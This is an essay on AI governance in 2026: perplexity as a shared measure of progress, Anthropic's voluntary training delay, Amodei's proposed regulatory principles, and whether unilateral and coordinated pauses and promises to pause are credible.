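Any agreement on pace needs a way to measure it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as unsure of the next word or piece of a word as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures. He acknowledged that they would show competitors where the company stood, but thought the urgency of shared safety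 measures outweighed that.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Suppose companies agreed not to go more than 0.05 below today's best model without outside approval (an invented limit). The leader would have needed more than two years to reach that limit at the old rate, but would need only about four months at the recent rate.

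Other companies could not use OpenAI's measure as it stands, because they don't have its code. They would need a shared text that none of them had trained on. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one person who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

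Eight days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Dozens of staff had already moved from building models to safety and security work, and the company was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior.

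Amodei was right to call six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If CA23's forecast of a lead of less than a month is accurate, six weeks could erase it, and few of Anthropic's other sacrifices put its lead at risk. But starting a training run six weeks late sets the company back by less than six weeks if its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors may have liked the company's caution, or the influence it might bring in Congress.

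In the same essay Amodei set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
2. Government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block training as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators would be compulsory.
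4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security could not go ahead.

The fifth principle is very close to what the Responsible Scaling Policy required of Anthropic until February, except that a regulator would enforce it. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. He prefers blocking unsafe models, because a company can then earn the right to continue by making its technology safer.

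He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the fourth principle. Anthropic is trying 14 days, and may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. If a generation of models takes four months to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60-to-90-day wait by at most 50 to 75%. Parekh notes that Amodei describes all the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

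### Pausing alone and pausing together

A company that pauses alone doesn't buy the world as much time as it gives up unless it has a long lead. Suppose the leader is four weeks ahead and stops for six. The second company reaches the same capability four weeks later than the leader would have, so the world gains four weeks, and the former leader is now two weeks behind. If it had been three months ahead, the world would have gained the full six weeks and the leader would still be in front. If every company stops for six weeks, the world gains six weeks whatever the gaps, and nobody changes places. (This assumes that rivals neither speed up when they see an opening nor slow down out of shame.)

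Stopping alone therefore calls for the more obvious kind of courage. The company accepts a definite loss for a benefit that depends partly on what others do next. Its leaders have to face investors, restless staff and the possibility of looking foolish. Stopping can also be rash, if they are too confident that rivals will follow. A developer four weeks ahead of a truly reckless rival might be right to keep going if there is no prospect of anyone else stopping.

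In a coordinated slowdown, no company has to give up its place, so each mainly fears being cheated. Each has to let outsiders see its training runs, accept limits alongside people it dislikes, and keep to the agreement even when it hears a rumour that another company has broken it. This takes less nerve than pausing alone, but more patience and willingness to trust a rival.

A company can easily blur the difference between preferring to slow down and promising to. It risks nothing by saying "We would slow down if everyone did" while everyone else is saying it. Johnson reads Amodei's essay as suggesting that Anthropic will not stand by while competitors pass it, and that its delay was meant to nudge them towards a larger halt. A company could turn that preference into a promise by naming its terms, such as offering to delay its next run by three months if OpenAI and Google did the same and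 METR confirmed it. A rival that refused would face pressure to explain why, and so would the company if a rival accepted and it then backed out.

Companies can also take turns making small commitments. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise within hours. OpenAI published its losses, and Anthropic could publish its own. A company takes only a small risk at each step before it learns whether the others will respond, so none of them needs exceptional courage.

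### New facts or cold feet

People who revise a promise usually say that circumstances have changed, and sometimes they are right. Nobody writing a policy in 2023 could have foreseen the circumstances of 2026, and practical wisdom may call for revising it. On a favourable reading, Anthropic learned that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It said so openly and replaced a rule that would have done harm with reports that outsiders could criticise. Nine months later it delayed a training run when no rule required it to. On the same reading, OpenAI recognised that concentrated power was the bigger danger and dropped a promise that would have helped concentrate it.

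The unfavourable reading is that both companies, much like Aristotle's rash men, made promises when it was easy and withdrew them when they were about to become hard to keep. The voluntary delay doesn't refute this. Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, so the delay doesn't show that it could hold back when it badly wanted to go ahead.

If a company breaks a promise to stop, "we changed our minds" is not enough of an answer. Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew that once he heard the Sirens, he would sincerely believe he ought to steer towards them. A promise to stop is likewise meant for a time when the company will have persuasive reasons to carry on. When those reasons arrive, including competition, their persuasiveness is little evidence of whether carrying on is courageous or rash.

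We can learn more from the terms of the promise. A company that sets its condition well before it is likely to apply can't fit the condition to a model it has just built. If the condition is observable, such as a test result or a date, people can tell whether it has been met. If outsiders make that judgement, it doesn't depend on the people who will lose money by it. And if the law forbids waiving the condition, or the company would forfeit a large sum by doing so, a company that waives it anyway probably has a serious reason. The conditions named so far meet these standards to varying degrees.

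| Condition | Set in advance? | Observable? | Judged by outsiders? | Costly to waive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival (2018) | Yes | Barely, since it turns on a rival's values and odds | No | No |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Yes | Largely | No | Some embarrassment |
| Anthropic would stop if safe AI seemed impossible (2026) | Yes | No, it is a belief | No | No |
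| Anthropic's training delay (to January 2027) | The date, but no published standard | Only the date | No | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (2026) | Yes | Yes, by embedded evaluators | They can check it, but not enforce it | No |
| Amodei's proposed power to block unsafe models | Yes, if Congress passes it | Depends on the thresholds | Yes | Yes |

The training delay will be the first of these promises to be tested. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic could strengthen the promise before then by publishing what progress would satisfy it and asking its embedded evaluators to say whether it had made that progress.

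Strict conditions also have drawbacks, so companies need some way to correct their promises. Evaluators can be slow or wrong, a company can train its models to pass a test without making them safer, and a sensible threshold may be silly a year later. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's call for blocking models that pass thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", and people will certainly argue about which improvements count as corresponding.

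A company could leave itself room to revise its policy without creating an escape. It could commit to a delay before any weakening took effect, say twelve months or one full generation of models, while remaining free to tighten the policy immediately. If it had really learned something, it would lose little by waiting, because the lesson would still hold a year later, but a change meant only to avoid an immediate burden would come too late to help.
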